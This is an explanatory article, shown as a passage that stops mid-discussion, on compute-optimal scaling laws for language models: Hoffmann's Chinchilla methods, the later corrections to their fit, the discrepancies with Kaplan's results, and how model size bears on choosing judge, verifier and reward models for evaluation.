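# Compute-Optimal Scaling and the Choice of Language Models for Evaluation

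## Parameters, tokens, compute and the kinds of evaluation work

A large language model predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its predictions improve when the model is larger and when it is trained on more text, and both require computing power. Compute-optimal scaling is the study of how best to divide a fixed amount of computing power between the two. In the standard reference, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained over 400 models and concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion, which works out at roughly 20 tokens (word pieces) per parameter (learned number). They then used this ratio to train Chinchilla, which outperformed DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, although Gopher was four times larger and took about as much computing power to train.

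People who evaluate AI systems often need one model to grade the output of another. The 20-to-1 rule is mostly no help in deciding how big the grader should be. Explaining why takes a few definitions and some multiplication.

### Parameters, tokens and loss

Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts. Nearly all of them are in large matrices. N is the number of parameters, and "model size" means N.

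Before a model processes a text, software splits it into word pieces called tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), an earlier OpenAI study, used web text in which 16.2 billion words became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. D is the number of tokens a model processes during pretraining, the long first stage of training in which it only predicts the next token.

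Pretraining loss measures how bad those guesses are. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, the loss on that token is −ln p, measured in nats. The pretraining loss is the average over many tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score 0.69 nats, and one that always gave it one tenth would score 2.30. Nobody can fully predict natural text, so even an ideal model would stay above zero.

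Post-training covers every later change to the parameters, such as fine-tuning on example conversations or on people's preferences between replies, and reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a high score. An exercise in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) takes students through the whole sequence for a small chatbot, from tokenisation through pretraining, "mid-training" and supervised fine-tuning to inference, which means running the finished model.

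Papers differ on whether N includes the embedding matrix, which has a row of numbers for each token in the model's vocabulary. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan's team left the embeddings out and Hoffmann's team included them. This choice changes N greatly for tiny models but hardly at all for large ones. Kaplan's team counted about 12 × layers × width² parameters outside the embeddings, where width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. One of their small models had two layers of width 128, which gives about 0.4 million parameters, while the embeddings for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens add another 6.4 million. With 48 layers of width 1,600, the embeddings add only about 5 percent. N below includes the embeddings.

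### Where 6ND and 2N come from

The usual unit of training cost is the FLOP, a floating-point operation: one addition or one multiplication. (FLOP/s, with the slash, is a speed.)

A layer whose matrix W has p rows and m columns has p × m parameters. To process a token, the layer multiplies a list of p numbers by W, using each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. A forward pass through all the layers of a model with N parameters therefore takes about 2N operations per token. Inference consists only of forward passes, so it also takes about 2N operations for each token in the prompt and the reply.

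Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. The derivation in How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, an online guide from Google DeepMind, goes like this. Write the layer as Y = XW, where X holds the inputs for a batch of tokens, and write L for the loss. The backward pass has two things to compute:

- the gradient for the parameters, ∂L/∂W = Xᵀ(∂L/∂Y), which tells the optimiser how to adjust W;
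- the gradient for the inputs, ∂L/∂X = (∂L/∂Y)Wᵀ, which the previous layer needs for its own calculation.

Each is a matrix multiplication as large as the forward one, so each costs another two operations per parameter per token. Two forward and four backward make six, and over D tokens the training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D.

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so C ≈ 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12) = 5.88 × 10^23 FLOPs. This is close to the published budget for Gopher, 5.76 × 10^23, which Chinchilla was meant to match. The close agreement is a little lucky, because the same formula gives only 5.04 × 10^23 for Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, while a fuller count by Hoffmann and colleagues gives 6.3 × 10^23. The two models' budgets are the same to within 10 or 20 percent, depending on how the compute is counted.

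The 6ND formula is accurate enough for most purposes. On six models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, Hoffmann's team found that their detailed count was between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) compares 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the formula with 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, a gap of about 6 percent. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the same formula to companies that must report their training compute, and allow an error of 30 percent either way.

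The formula mainly leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the others in its context. That work grows with the length of the text and uses no parameters. According to How To Scale Your Model, attention takes more compute than the rest of the calculation only when the context is longer than about eight times the model's width. For Chinchilla, whose width is 8,192, that happens at around 65,000 tokens. A grader processing short answers stays far below that length, but one processing the full log of a day's work by an AI agent might reach it, and 2N per token would then understate the compute by half or more.

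The formula also shows that a smaller model can take more compute to train than a larger one. The European Commission's worked examples include a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOPs, and one with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10^23. The smaller model took about 1.7 times as much compute to train, but it needs less than a sixth as much per token to run.

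Dividing 6ND by 2N gives 3D, so a model's inference compute equals its training compute once it has processed three times as many tokens in use as in pretraining. For Chinchilla, that is 4.2 trillion tokens.

All of this assumes a dense model, one that uses every parameter on every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of its dense blocks with a set of parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. Its active parameters, the ones used to process a single token, are therefore a fraction of its total parameters, which include every expert.

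Mixtral 8x7B, for instance, has 47 billion parameters in total and about 13 billion active, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026). The active count is the one to use in 6ND and 2N, as Erben and colleagues recommend, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that all 47 billion still have to be loaded into memory. The gap between total and active parameters is much wider in Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and activates about 104 billion, according to 问舟's report for the news site IT之家, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (2026). It needs about one and a half times as many operations per token as Chinchilla, and its parameters take up 5.6 terabytes at 16-bit precision, more than any desktop machine can hold.

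### Judges, verifiers and reward models

An evaluator is a model that assesses outputs, and the tested model is the one that produced them. One model can fill both roles. Evaluators come in three common kinds.

A judge is a general language model that is given grading instructions in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue. Reply A is that air scatters blue light more strongly than red, and reply B is that the sky reflects the sea. The judge receives the question, both replies and an instruction to pick the better one, and it outputs "A", often after a few paragraphs of reasoning.

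A verifier checks whether a single answer is correct. For example, it should reject this proof that 2 = 1: let a = b; then a² = ab; then a² − b² = ab − b²; then (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b); then a + b = b; so 2 = 1. The step to a + b = b is invalid because it divides by a − b, which is zero. A verifier can accept wrong answers or reject correct ones, so it needs two scores. The true positive rate is the share of correct answers it accepts, and the true negative rate is the share of wrong answers it rejects. A verifier that accepted everything would be useless despite a true positive rate of 100 percent, because its true negative rate would be zero.

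A reward model gives a reply a numerical score. Developers usually make one by taking an existing language model, replacing the part that outputs next-token probabilities with one that outputs a single score, and fine-tuning it on pairs of replies that people have ranked. If a customer asks for help with a late parcel, the reward model might give 1.8 to a reply that explains how to file a claim and −0.4 to one that tells the customer to wait. Only the difference between the scores is meaningful, and in the most common setup, a gap of 2.2 predicts that people would prefer the first reply about 90 percent of the time.

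A judge can take far more compute to run than a reward model. A dense judge with 70 billion parameters that reads 2,000 tokens and generates 500 uses 2 × (7 × 10^10) × 2,500 = 3.5 × 10^14 operations. A reward model with 8 billion parameters that scores a 700-token exchange generates no text and uses about 1.1 × 10^13 operations, roughly a thirtieth as many.

### Three decisions about model size

"What size of model?" can mean three different things, and the answers need not resemble each other.

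**Training a model from scratch.** The developer uses the full 6ND FLOPs. Hoffmann and colleagues observe that this compute budget is often known in advance, since a lab knows how many chips it has and for how long, and that a lab can usually train a very large model only once. They therefore fix C and look for the N and D that minimise the pretraining loss L(N, D) subject to FLOPs(N, D) = C. This is the only one of the three questions they answered. They were pleased that Chinchilla, being smaller than Gopher, also takes less compute to run, but their objective accounts for neither inference compute nor skill at grading.

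**Fine-tuning an evaluator from an existing base.** The base's developer has already paid for pretraining. The evaluator's builder pays for the fine-tuning compute and the human judgements to fine-tune on, and wants the fewest wrong verdicts on new cases rather than the lowest next-token loss. Fine-tuning takes far less compute than pretraining. With a base of 8 billion parameters and 100,000 pairs of replies at 1,000 tokens a pair, one pass over the data takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^8 = 4.8 × 10^18 operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of Chinchilla's pretraining compute. Paying people to rank the pairs may well be the larger expense. The number of pretraining tokens, D, is a main variable in Hoffmann's problem, but here it was fixed when the base's developer stopped pretraining.

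Under the European Commission's guidelines, too, a developer's count of training compute for its main model need not include the compute used to train a reward model or run evaluations. Erben and colleagues similarly recommend that when a frozen preference model only supplies scores during training, the developer should count the operations used to run it but not those used to train it.

**Picking a finished model.** The developer has already paid for pretraining and post-training, so the user pays only to run the model, either on their own hardware or at a provider's price per token. The aim is to make the fewest grading errors for a given budget, or to minimise cost at a tolerable error rate. Ten thousand verdicts from the 70-billion-parameter judge above would take 3.5 × 10^18 operations. The user has no training budget to divide between parameters and tokens, and the model's tokens-per-parameter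 ratio is already fixed. Whether larger finished models grade better needs to be measured directly.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is an example of how much the ratio can leave out. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face offers the model's 2.8 trillion parameters for download, so a user can have it without paying for any of its training. The company made it from an earlier model, K3, through large-scale reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task, and also replaced some of the attention layers. Agent Arena, a leaderboard, uses real user sessions to estimate how far a model improves on the average one. K3 scored +0.9 percent and K3.1 Pro scored +5.1 percent, as 问舟 reported. Those sessions measure work as an agent, not grading, but a buyer who looked only at N and D would have had little reason to expect the difference.

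When the finished model is itself under test, the research question determines which models to use, though cost may limit the options. For example, a study of how some behaviour changes with size needs models of several sizes, including ones that perform poorly.

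## Estimating the best model size for a training budget

In the two years before Chinchilla, developers spent their growing budgets on bigger models and hardly at all on more text. Hoffmann and colleagues list five dense models from the period. Google's LaMDA had 137 billion parameters and was trained on 168 billion tokens. OpenAI's GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1 (178 billion) and Gopher (280 billion) were each trained on about 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3, but was trained on only 270 billion tokens, or about half a token per parameter.

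The developers were largely following the advice of Kaplan and colleagues, who had trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. They found that the best model size grew in proportion to C^0.73 and the best number of tokens in proportion to C^0.27. On those figures, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 10^0.73 ≈ 5.4 times larger and train it on only 10^0.27 ≈ 1.9 times as many tokens. (Hoffmann's team quotes the factors as 5.5 and 1.8.) Because a larger model needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss, they reasoned that reaching a low loss with the least compute meant training a very large model and stopping well before it converged, that is, before further training stopped helping. The extra tokens would mostly go into larger batches, the groups of tokens processed between parameter updates, so the number of updates would grow only as C^0.03.

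Kaplan and colleagues noticed that this advice could not hold indefinitely as compute budgets grew. Eventually, their trend for loss against compute predicted a lower loss than their trend for data allowed, given how little data the advice called for. The two trends crossed at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, or 8.6 × 10^23 FLOPs, though they warned that this estimate might be off by a factor of ten either way. Gopher's training budget was two thirds of the estimated crossing point.

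Hoffmann and colleagues agreed that training should stop before convergence but disagreed about how early. They estimated the best split in three ways, all of which involved training many models of different sizes for different lengths of time and recording the losses.

The learning-rate schedule matters to all three. The learning rate sets how far each step moves the parameters, and developers usually lower it gradually over a run. In these experiments it followed a cosine curve down to a tenth of its peak. Halfway through such a schedule the learning rate is still high, so the loss is worse than in a run planned to end there. The intermediate losses of one long run therefore don't show what shorter runs would have achieved. Hoffmann's team found that a schedule more than 25 percent longer than the run clearly worsened the final loss, so they matched the schedule to the length of each run.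 Kaplan's team had used one schedule for all their models, which is one of several reasons for the gap between the two results.

### The envelope of training curves

For the first estimate, Hoffmann and colleagues trained models ranging from 70 million to over 10 billion parameters, with four runs at each size. The longest of the four runs was 16 times as long as the shortest.

Each run gives a curve of loss against compute. A model with 1 billion parameters uses 6 × 10^9 FLOPs per token, so after 10 billion tokens it has used 6 × 10^19 FLOPs. A model with 10 billion parameters uses the same amount in 1 billion tokens, when it is still early in training, so the smaller model probably has the lower loss at that point. With more compute, the smaller model's curve flattens and the larger model reaches a lower loss. The envelope is the lower edge of all the curves drawn on one chart, and it shows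 the lowest loss that any of the models reached at each amount of compute.

The team smoothed the curves, filled in the gaps between measurements, and read the envelope at 1,500 amounts of compute, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. At each one they noted which run had the lowest loss, how large its model was, and how many tokens it had processed. Then they fitted a power law, N = k × C^a. Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line,

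log N = log k + a × log C,

so the exponent a is just the slope of the line through the points. It came out at 0.50, and the matching exponent for tokens was also 0.50. All the winning points lay in the last 15 percent of their runs, as one would expect if the learning rate has to come down before a model does its best.

### IsoFLOP curves

The envelope method finds the best size indirectly, by checking which of the available runs has the lowest loss at a given budget. The IsoFLOP method fixes the budget and varies the size. Hoffmann and colleagues chose nine budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOPs and trained models of various sizes, up to 16 billion parameters, at each. The budget C and the model size N determine the number of training tokens, D = C/(6N). At the largest budget, a model with 1 billion parameters gets 500 billion tokens, one with 5 billion gets 100 billion, and one with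 16 billion gets 31 billion.

Plotting final loss against model size for one budget gives a valley. On the left are models too small to make good use of all their text, and on the right are models that ran out of budget early. To find the bottom, the team fitted a parabola in the logarithm of the size,

L = p × (log N)² + q × log N + r,

whose lowest point is at log N = −q/(2p). That gives one best size per budget, and a straight line through the nine best sizes, again on logarithmic axes, gives the exponent. For size it was 0.49 and for tokens 0.51. A smaller version of the experiment, with four budgets, gave a size exponent of 0.50 on C4, a public collection of web pages, and 0.53 on computer code from GitHub.

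This method became popular. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) find it in work from Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft, Amazon and Waymo, among others, and attribute its appeal to its simplicity, since it requires fitting only parabolas and straight lines. But the loss curve is not exactly a parabola. Unless loss improves at the same rate with model size as with data, one side of the curve is steeper than the other, and the minimum of the fitted parabola is slightly to one side of the true minimum.

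To measure this error, Czech and colleagues generated noise-free losses from the published Chinchilla formula, applied the IsoFLOP method, and compared the result with the known optimum. The parabola's estimate was off by the same factor at every budget, so the fitted scaling law had the right exponent but the wrong coefficient. When the model sizes ranged from half to twice the optimum, the predicted number of tokens at 10^24 FLOPs was 0.3 percent too low. Even with sizes from a sixteenth to sixteen times the optimum, it was only 5.1 percent too low. The error is worse when experimenters misjudge which model size will give the lowest loss and their guesses drift as the budget grows, because then the exponent is also wrong and the error increases with the distance of the extrapolation.

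They also recovered the points from Meta's published IsoFLOP curves for Llama 3. At the scale of the 405-billion-parameter model, the IsoFLOP method gave an optimal number of tokens about 60 percent higher than a direct fit of the whole loss surface did. If the direct fit is right, following the IsoFLOP estimate would waste 6.5 percent of the training budget. The waste is small relative to the error because the IsoFLOP curve is nearly flat around its minimum.

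Marin's more recent *About Delphi* extends the IsoFLOP approach to larger budgets, with a family of open models trained at budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 1 × 10^23 FLOPs. The team used the smaller models to forecast the final loss of the largest, which has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens. The forecast, registered in advance, was within 0.2 percent of the actual loss, although it relied on 300 times less compute than the run. This is good evidence that losses can be extrapolated a long way when the experiments are consistent. It is weaker evidence about how to split compute between parameters and tokens, since a forecast can get the loss right for a model that is somewhat too large or too small.

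### The parametric law

Neither of these methods gives a formula for the loss itself. For their third estimate, Hoffmann and colleagues assumed one and fitted it to the final losses of all their runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. It corresponds to the entropy of natural text, the part that nobody could predict. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, even after perfect training. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens, which limits both the sample of text and the number of training steps. A and B set how large these two penalties are, while α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

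The published coefficients are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. These are rounded, and the rounding matters. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found more digits in comments that Hoffmann's team had left in their paper's source file: E = 1.6934, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849. The calculations below use the unrounded values.

The law gives Gopher a parameter penalty of 0.05 nats and a data penalty of 0.22, compared with 0.09 and 0.14 for Chinchilla. With the irreducible loss included, the predicted totals are 1.97 for Gopher and 1.92 for Chinchilla. Most of Gopher's avoidable loss came from training on too little text.

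Both penalties shrink slowly. Halving the parameter penalty takes about 8 times as many parameters, and halving the data penalty takes about 11 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues cite theory to support the law's general form. In simple two-layer networks, the parameter penalty should fall as 1/N^0.5, and known limits on this kind of training prevent the data penalty from falling faster than 1/D^0.5. Both fitted exponents are well below 0.5, and no theory predicted their values.

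Fitting the law means finding the five numbers that bring its predictions closest to the measured losses. Hoffmann's team compared the logarithms of predicted and measured loss and scored the differences with the Huber loss, which squares small errors but grows only in proportion to large ones, so that a few unusual runs don't dominate the fit. An optimisation algorithm then adjusted the five numbers to lower the score. Such algorithms can stop at a combination that no small change improves, even when a better one exists elsewhere, so the team ran the algorithm from each of 4,500 starting combinations on a grid and kept the best result.

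This recipe is now standard, but Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, show that it can hide a lot of uncertainty. They took four published sets of training runs, including a reconstruction of Hoffmann's, and searched each for alternative coefficients that fit the data at least as well as the recipe's. They then extrapolated the competing laws to 300 times the largest training budget. Depending on the dataset, the most optimistic and most pessimistic laws differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute they predicted for the same loss. They were looking for the extremes, so a typical pair of good fits would differ less. A 300-fold extrapolation is not far-fetched, since Gopher's budget is 192 times the largest IsoFLOP budget in Hoffmann's experiments.

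Some of that ambiguity comes from poor optimisation and can be fixed. Czech and colleagues observe that once α and β are chosen, ordinary linear regression gives the best E, A and B. That leaves two unknowns to search instead of five, few enough to check a fine grid of combinations. Some of the ambiguity also comes from the data, and a better algorithm can't remove it.

### Deriving the best size

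With a formula for the loss, finding the best split is a calculus exercise. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, write it out in full. Since C = 6ND, substituting D = C/(6N) into the law leaves N as the only unknown:

L(N) = E + A × N^(−α) + B × (6/C)^β × N^β.

As N grows, the second term falls and the third rises, because every added parameter takes tokens away. The lowest loss is where the two effects cancel, which is where the derivative is zero:

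−αA × N^(−α−1) + βB × (6/C)^β × N^(β−1) = 0.

Multiplying by N and writing D back in makes the condition easier to read:

α × (A/N^α) = β × (B/D^β).

On a fixed budget, making a model 1 percent larger reduces the parameter penalty by α percent, but it also removes 1 percent of the training tokens, which raises the data penalty by β percent. At the best size, the reduction and the increase are the same amount, so α times the parameter penalty equals β times the data penalty. For Gopher, the first product is 0.018 and the second is 0.063, so a smaller model trained on more tokens would have done better.

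Solving for N and D gives

N_opt = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)),

D_opt = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)),

where G = (αA/(βB))^(1/(α+β)).

The exponent for model size has β in its numerator because a large β means the data penalty shrinks quickly as tokens are added. The model then soon has enough text, and the rest of the budget can go into parameters. With the fitted values, the exponent for model size is β/(α+β) = 0.2849/0.6241 = 0.46, and the exponent for tokens is 0.54.

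Dividing D_opt by N_opt gives the best number of tokens per parameter:

D_opt/N_opt = (1/G²) × (C/6)^((α−β)/(α+β)).

If α equals β, the exponent on C is zero, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters is (B/A)^(1/α) at every budget. This is where a rule like "20 tokens per parameter" comes from. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that for α around 0.35, the ratio is 20 when B is about 2.85 times A.

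If the exponents are close but not equal, the ratio of training tokens to parameters changes with compute. With the original fit, it grows as C^0.087, or 22 percent for each tenfold increase in compute. With Kaplan's exponents, it would change as C^(0.27−0.73) = C^(−0.46), falling by almost two thirds for the same increase.

### Gopher's budget as a worked example

The size exponents from the three methods, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, are close to each other and far from Kaplan's 0.73. Hoffmann and colleagues ran one direct comparison at 10^21 FLOPs, where Kaplan's formula gives an optimal size of 4.68 billion parameters and the envelope method gives 2.86 billion. They trained a model with 4.74 billion parameters on about 35 billion tokens and one with 2.80 billion parameters on about 60 billion tokens. The smaller model had the lower final loss.

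At that scale the two recommendations differ by a factor of only 1.6. Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOPs is 576 times larger, and over that distance the exponents pull them far apart. Kaplan's size grows by 576^0.73 ≈ 104, to about 480 billion parameters, while the envelope method's grows by 576^0.50 = 24, to about 69 billion. (The published figure, from the full fit, is 67 billion.)

The parametric law gives a smaller answer still. With the unrounded coefficients:

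- C/6 = 9.6 × 10^22
- G = (0.3392 × 406.4 / (0.2849 × 410.7))^(1/0.6241) = 1.30
- N_opt = 1.30 × (9.6 × 10^22)^0.4565 = 4.0 × 10^10
- D_opt = 9.6 × 10^22 / (4.0 × 10^10) = 2.4 × 10^12

The best model for Gopher's budget would have about 40 billion parameters and be trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, or roughly 60 tokens per parameter, far more than the usual 20. Repeating the calculation with the rounded coefficients gives 32 billion parameters and over 90 tokens per parameter, because changing the third decimal place of an exponent has a large effect when the base is around 10^22.

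The three methods therefore agree much more closely on the exponent than on the model size. For this budget, the envelope method gives 67 billion parameters, the IsoFLOP method about 61 billion (interpolating from the paper's figures), and the parametric fit 40 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the low figure to the smaller runs, which their fit treated partly as outliers. Besiroglu and colleagues later traced it to an optimiser that had stopped too early, and their corrected fit brings the parametric method back to about 20 tokens per parameter.

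The disagreement over model size barely affects the loss. Under the original law, a model with 40 billion parameters trained on 2.4 trillion tokens has a loss of 1.918, and one with 67 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens has a loss of 1.921, a difference of 0.003 nats. Gopher's loss of 1.967 is 0.049 above the optimum. By the same law, a well-proportioned model could have matched it with about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOPs, less than a third of the compute used to train Gopher.

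DeepMind built Chinchilla near the top of the range, at 70 billion parameters, and cites the dataset and computational efficiency as the reasons. The dataset did limit the choice, since a 40-billion-parameter model would have needed all of its roughly 2.35 trillion tokens. That total is calculated from the paper's list of how many passes Chinchilla made over each part of the dataset.

### What a larger budget buys

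The table shows how Hoffmann and colleagues' recommendations change with scale. The compute figures come from the envelope method. The last column shows how many tokens the original parametric fit recommends for the same model size. Training on that many tokens would take a larger compute budget than the one listed.

| Parameters | Training compute (FLOPs) | Multiple of Gopher's budget | Tokens, envelope method | Tokens, original parametric fit |
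|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.21 × 10^20 | 1/4,761 | 20.2 billion | 27.1 billion |
| 10 billion | 1.23 × 10^22 | 1/46 | 205.1 billion | 410.1 billion |
| 67 billion | 5.76 × 10^23 | 1 | 1.5 trillion | 4.1 trillion |
| 175 billion | 3.85 × 10^24 | 6.7 | 3.7 trillion | 12.0 trillion |
| 280 billion | 9.90 × 10^24 | 17.2 | 5.9 trillion | 20.1 trillion |
| 520 billion | 3.43 × 10^25 | 59.5 | 11.0 trillion | 43.5 trillion |
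| 1 trillion | 1.27 × 10^26 | 221.3 | 21.2 trillion | 94.1 trillion |

Going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters takes about 100 times the compute, because the number of tokens has to grow tenfold as well. Ten times the compute therefore allows only about 3.2 times (the square root of ten) as many parameters and as many tokens. Compute rises by nearly that much, 8.9 times, between the rows for 175 billion and 520 billion parameters, and the parameters and tokens both roughly triple. With ten times Gopher's compute budget, the best model would have about 210 billion parameters and be trained on about 4.6 trillion tokens.

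Loss falls slowly as compute grows. Under the original law, each tenfold increase in compute, divided optimally between model size and training data, shrinks the avoidable part of the loss (everything above E) by 30 percent. A tenfold increase over Gopher's budget would lower the loss from 1.92 to 1.85. Halving the avoidable part would take almost 90 times the compute.

The table also shows how oversized the earlier models were. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters called for 3.7 trillion tokens, 12 times what it got, and Gopher's size would have suited a budget 17 times larger. (In their running text, Hoffmann's team give 4.2 trillion tokens and 4.41 × 10^24 FLOPs for a model of GPT-3's size, which does not match their own table. The conclusion is the same with either figure.)

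The last two columns show that the small difference between α and β has a large effect. The envelope method stays at 20 or 21 tokens per parameter throughout, while the original parametric fit rises from 27 at 1 billion parameters to 94 at 1 trillion. The methods are fairly close at the small end, where the experiments were run, but at a trillion parameters their estimates of how much text to collect differ more than fourfold.

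### Limits the authors acknowledge

Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable large-scale runs, Chinchilla and Gopher, and none between those and their small experiments. The comparison was also not perfectly controlled, because Chinchilla used a different optimiser (AdamW instead of Adam), a slightly different tokeniser, a different mix of the training data, and a higher-precision copy of its parameters during training. The team found that the change of optimiser alone improved the loss. Chinchilla's better performance is good evidence that Gopher's 280 billion parameters were too many for the budget. It is very little evidence on whether 70 billion was better than 40 billion, since the predicted difference is so small that other details of training could easily outweigh it.

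The second limit is that the experiments made less than one pass over the available text, so the models almost always saw new tokens. In the parametric law, the data penalty falls with every token processed, whether or not the model has seen it before. If a developer trained on the same small collection a hundred times, the law would predict a low loss, but the model would presumably have memorised its training data. Chinchilla went slightly beyond the tested conditions, with 3.4 passes over Wikipedia and 1.24 over its main collection of web pages. The recommended number of training tokens for a 175-billion-parameter model already exceeds everything DeepMind had collected. Czech and colleagues list later versions of the law with extra terms for repeated data and overfitting.

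The last problem is that all three methods assume the best model size follows a power law, a straight line on logarithmic axes, when the true relationship may curve. When Hoffmann's team fitted separate lines to the first, middle and final thirds of the points along the envelope, the best size grew more slowly at high compute. A single line through all the points would then overshoot at larger budgets, and the best large models would be smaller than the table lists. The team noted this possibility but did not account for it in their estimates.

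## How firm the 20-tokens-per-parameter rule is

For Gopher's compute budget, the parametric fit gave an optimal size of 40 billion parameters, while the other two methods gave 61 to 67 billion. If the parametric fit was right, Chinchilla was much too big. But all three methods used the same family of training runs, so a mistake in the fitting was at least as likely.

### The fitting error

Besiroglu and colleagues had no access to the raw results, so they recovered them from a chart. Hoffmann's team had published a scatter plot with one dot per training run, showing model size and compute by position and loss by colour. The image file stored the position and colour of every dot. The colour scale had only 256 shades, so the recovered losses are accurate to about 0.01. This gave 245 of the 400-odd runs. Besiroglu's team set aside five with strangely high losses, all among the runs with the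 fewest tokens per parameter, and refitted the law to the other 240:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

The parameter term is close to the original, but the irreducible loss and the data term differ a lot. The original values were E = 1.6934 for the irreducible loss, and B = 410.7 and β = 0.2849 for the data term.

One of the two faults was rounding. The paper printed β as 0.28, dropping 0.0049. At 10^11 tokens, this raises the data penalty by about 13 percent, so the printed formula predicts losses that are too high. Rounding explains most of the visible misfit, but not the 40-billion-parameter recommendation, which comes from the unrounded coefficients.

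The more serious fault was that Hoffmann's optimisation code averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. That made the score hundreds of times smaller, so further improvements looked negligible and the optimiser stopped early. One of the lead authors later confirmed this.

The same fault made the error bars implausibly narrow. Hoffmann's team put the exponent for model size between 0.454 and 0.455, a precision that Besiroglu estimates would have required about 600,000 training runs. The team had calculated the error bars by refitting the law to many resampled versions of the data, but each refit stopped almost where it started, so the results barely differed. With the optimiser working, the exponent is 0.513 with a standard error of about 0.02.

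Here is the Gopher example again with the corrected coefficients:

- C/6 = 9.6 × 10^22
- G = (0.3478 × 482.01 / (0.3658 × 2085.43))^(1/0.7136) = 0.120
- N_opt = 0.120 × (9.6 × 10^22)^0.5126 = 7.2 × 10^10
- D_opt = 9.6 × 10^22 / (7.2 × 10^10) = 1.3 × 10^12

Under the corrected fit, the best model has about 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion training tokens, or 18 tokens per parameter, which is very close to Chinchilla. The best ratio falls by about 6 percent with each tenfold increase in compute, whereas under the original fit it rose by 22 percent. Chinchilla's predicted advantage over Gopher also shrinks, from 0.047 nats to 0.026.

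This removes the contradiction between the methods but adds no new training runs, and the remaining uncertainty grows as the rule is extrapolated further beyond the experiments' compute budgets. Suppose the best ratio were exactly 20 at 3 × 10^21 FLOPs, the largest IsoFLOP budget in the experiments, and that parameters and tokens grew about equally from there. Besiroglu's 80 percent interval for the exponent would then give a range of 16 to 25 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, and 12 to 32 at 10^26 FLOPs.

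### Why Kaplan's team got a different answer

Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.73 is far outside that interval. In 2024, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues ran an experiment close to Kaplan's and then corrected it one step at a time (*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*). They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, on two collections of web text, in over 900 runs. The predicted sizes in the table come from the RefinedWeb runs.

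| Setup | Size exponent, RefinedWeb | Size exponent, OpenWebText2 | Predicted best size at Chinchilla's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's choices | 0.835 | 0.864 | 3 trillion |
| Last layer counted | 0.706 | 0.699 | 787 billion |
| Warmup shortened as well | 0.602 | 0.603 | 292 billion |
| Optimiser tuned as well | 0.497 | 0.518 | 77 billion |

The last layer of a language model turns its internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan's team left this layer out of both the parameter count and the compute. Leaving it out understates the compute by about 10 percent for the largest of Porian's models and about 90 percent for the smallest. Small models therefore seemed to have far fewer parameters and use far less compute than they did, which made the line of best size against compute too steep. On RefinedWeb, counting the layer accounts for 38 percent of the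 total fall in the exponent.

Warmup is the start of training, when the learning rate rises from near zero to its peak. Kaplan's team used 3,000 warmup steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, at every model size. Many of the small models would ideally have finished training before warmup ended. They needed extra tokens to get through it, so the best number of tokens came out too high at small budgets and seemed to grow too slowly as budgets increased. Porian's team gave each model as many warmup tokens as it had parameters, which accounts for another 31 percent.

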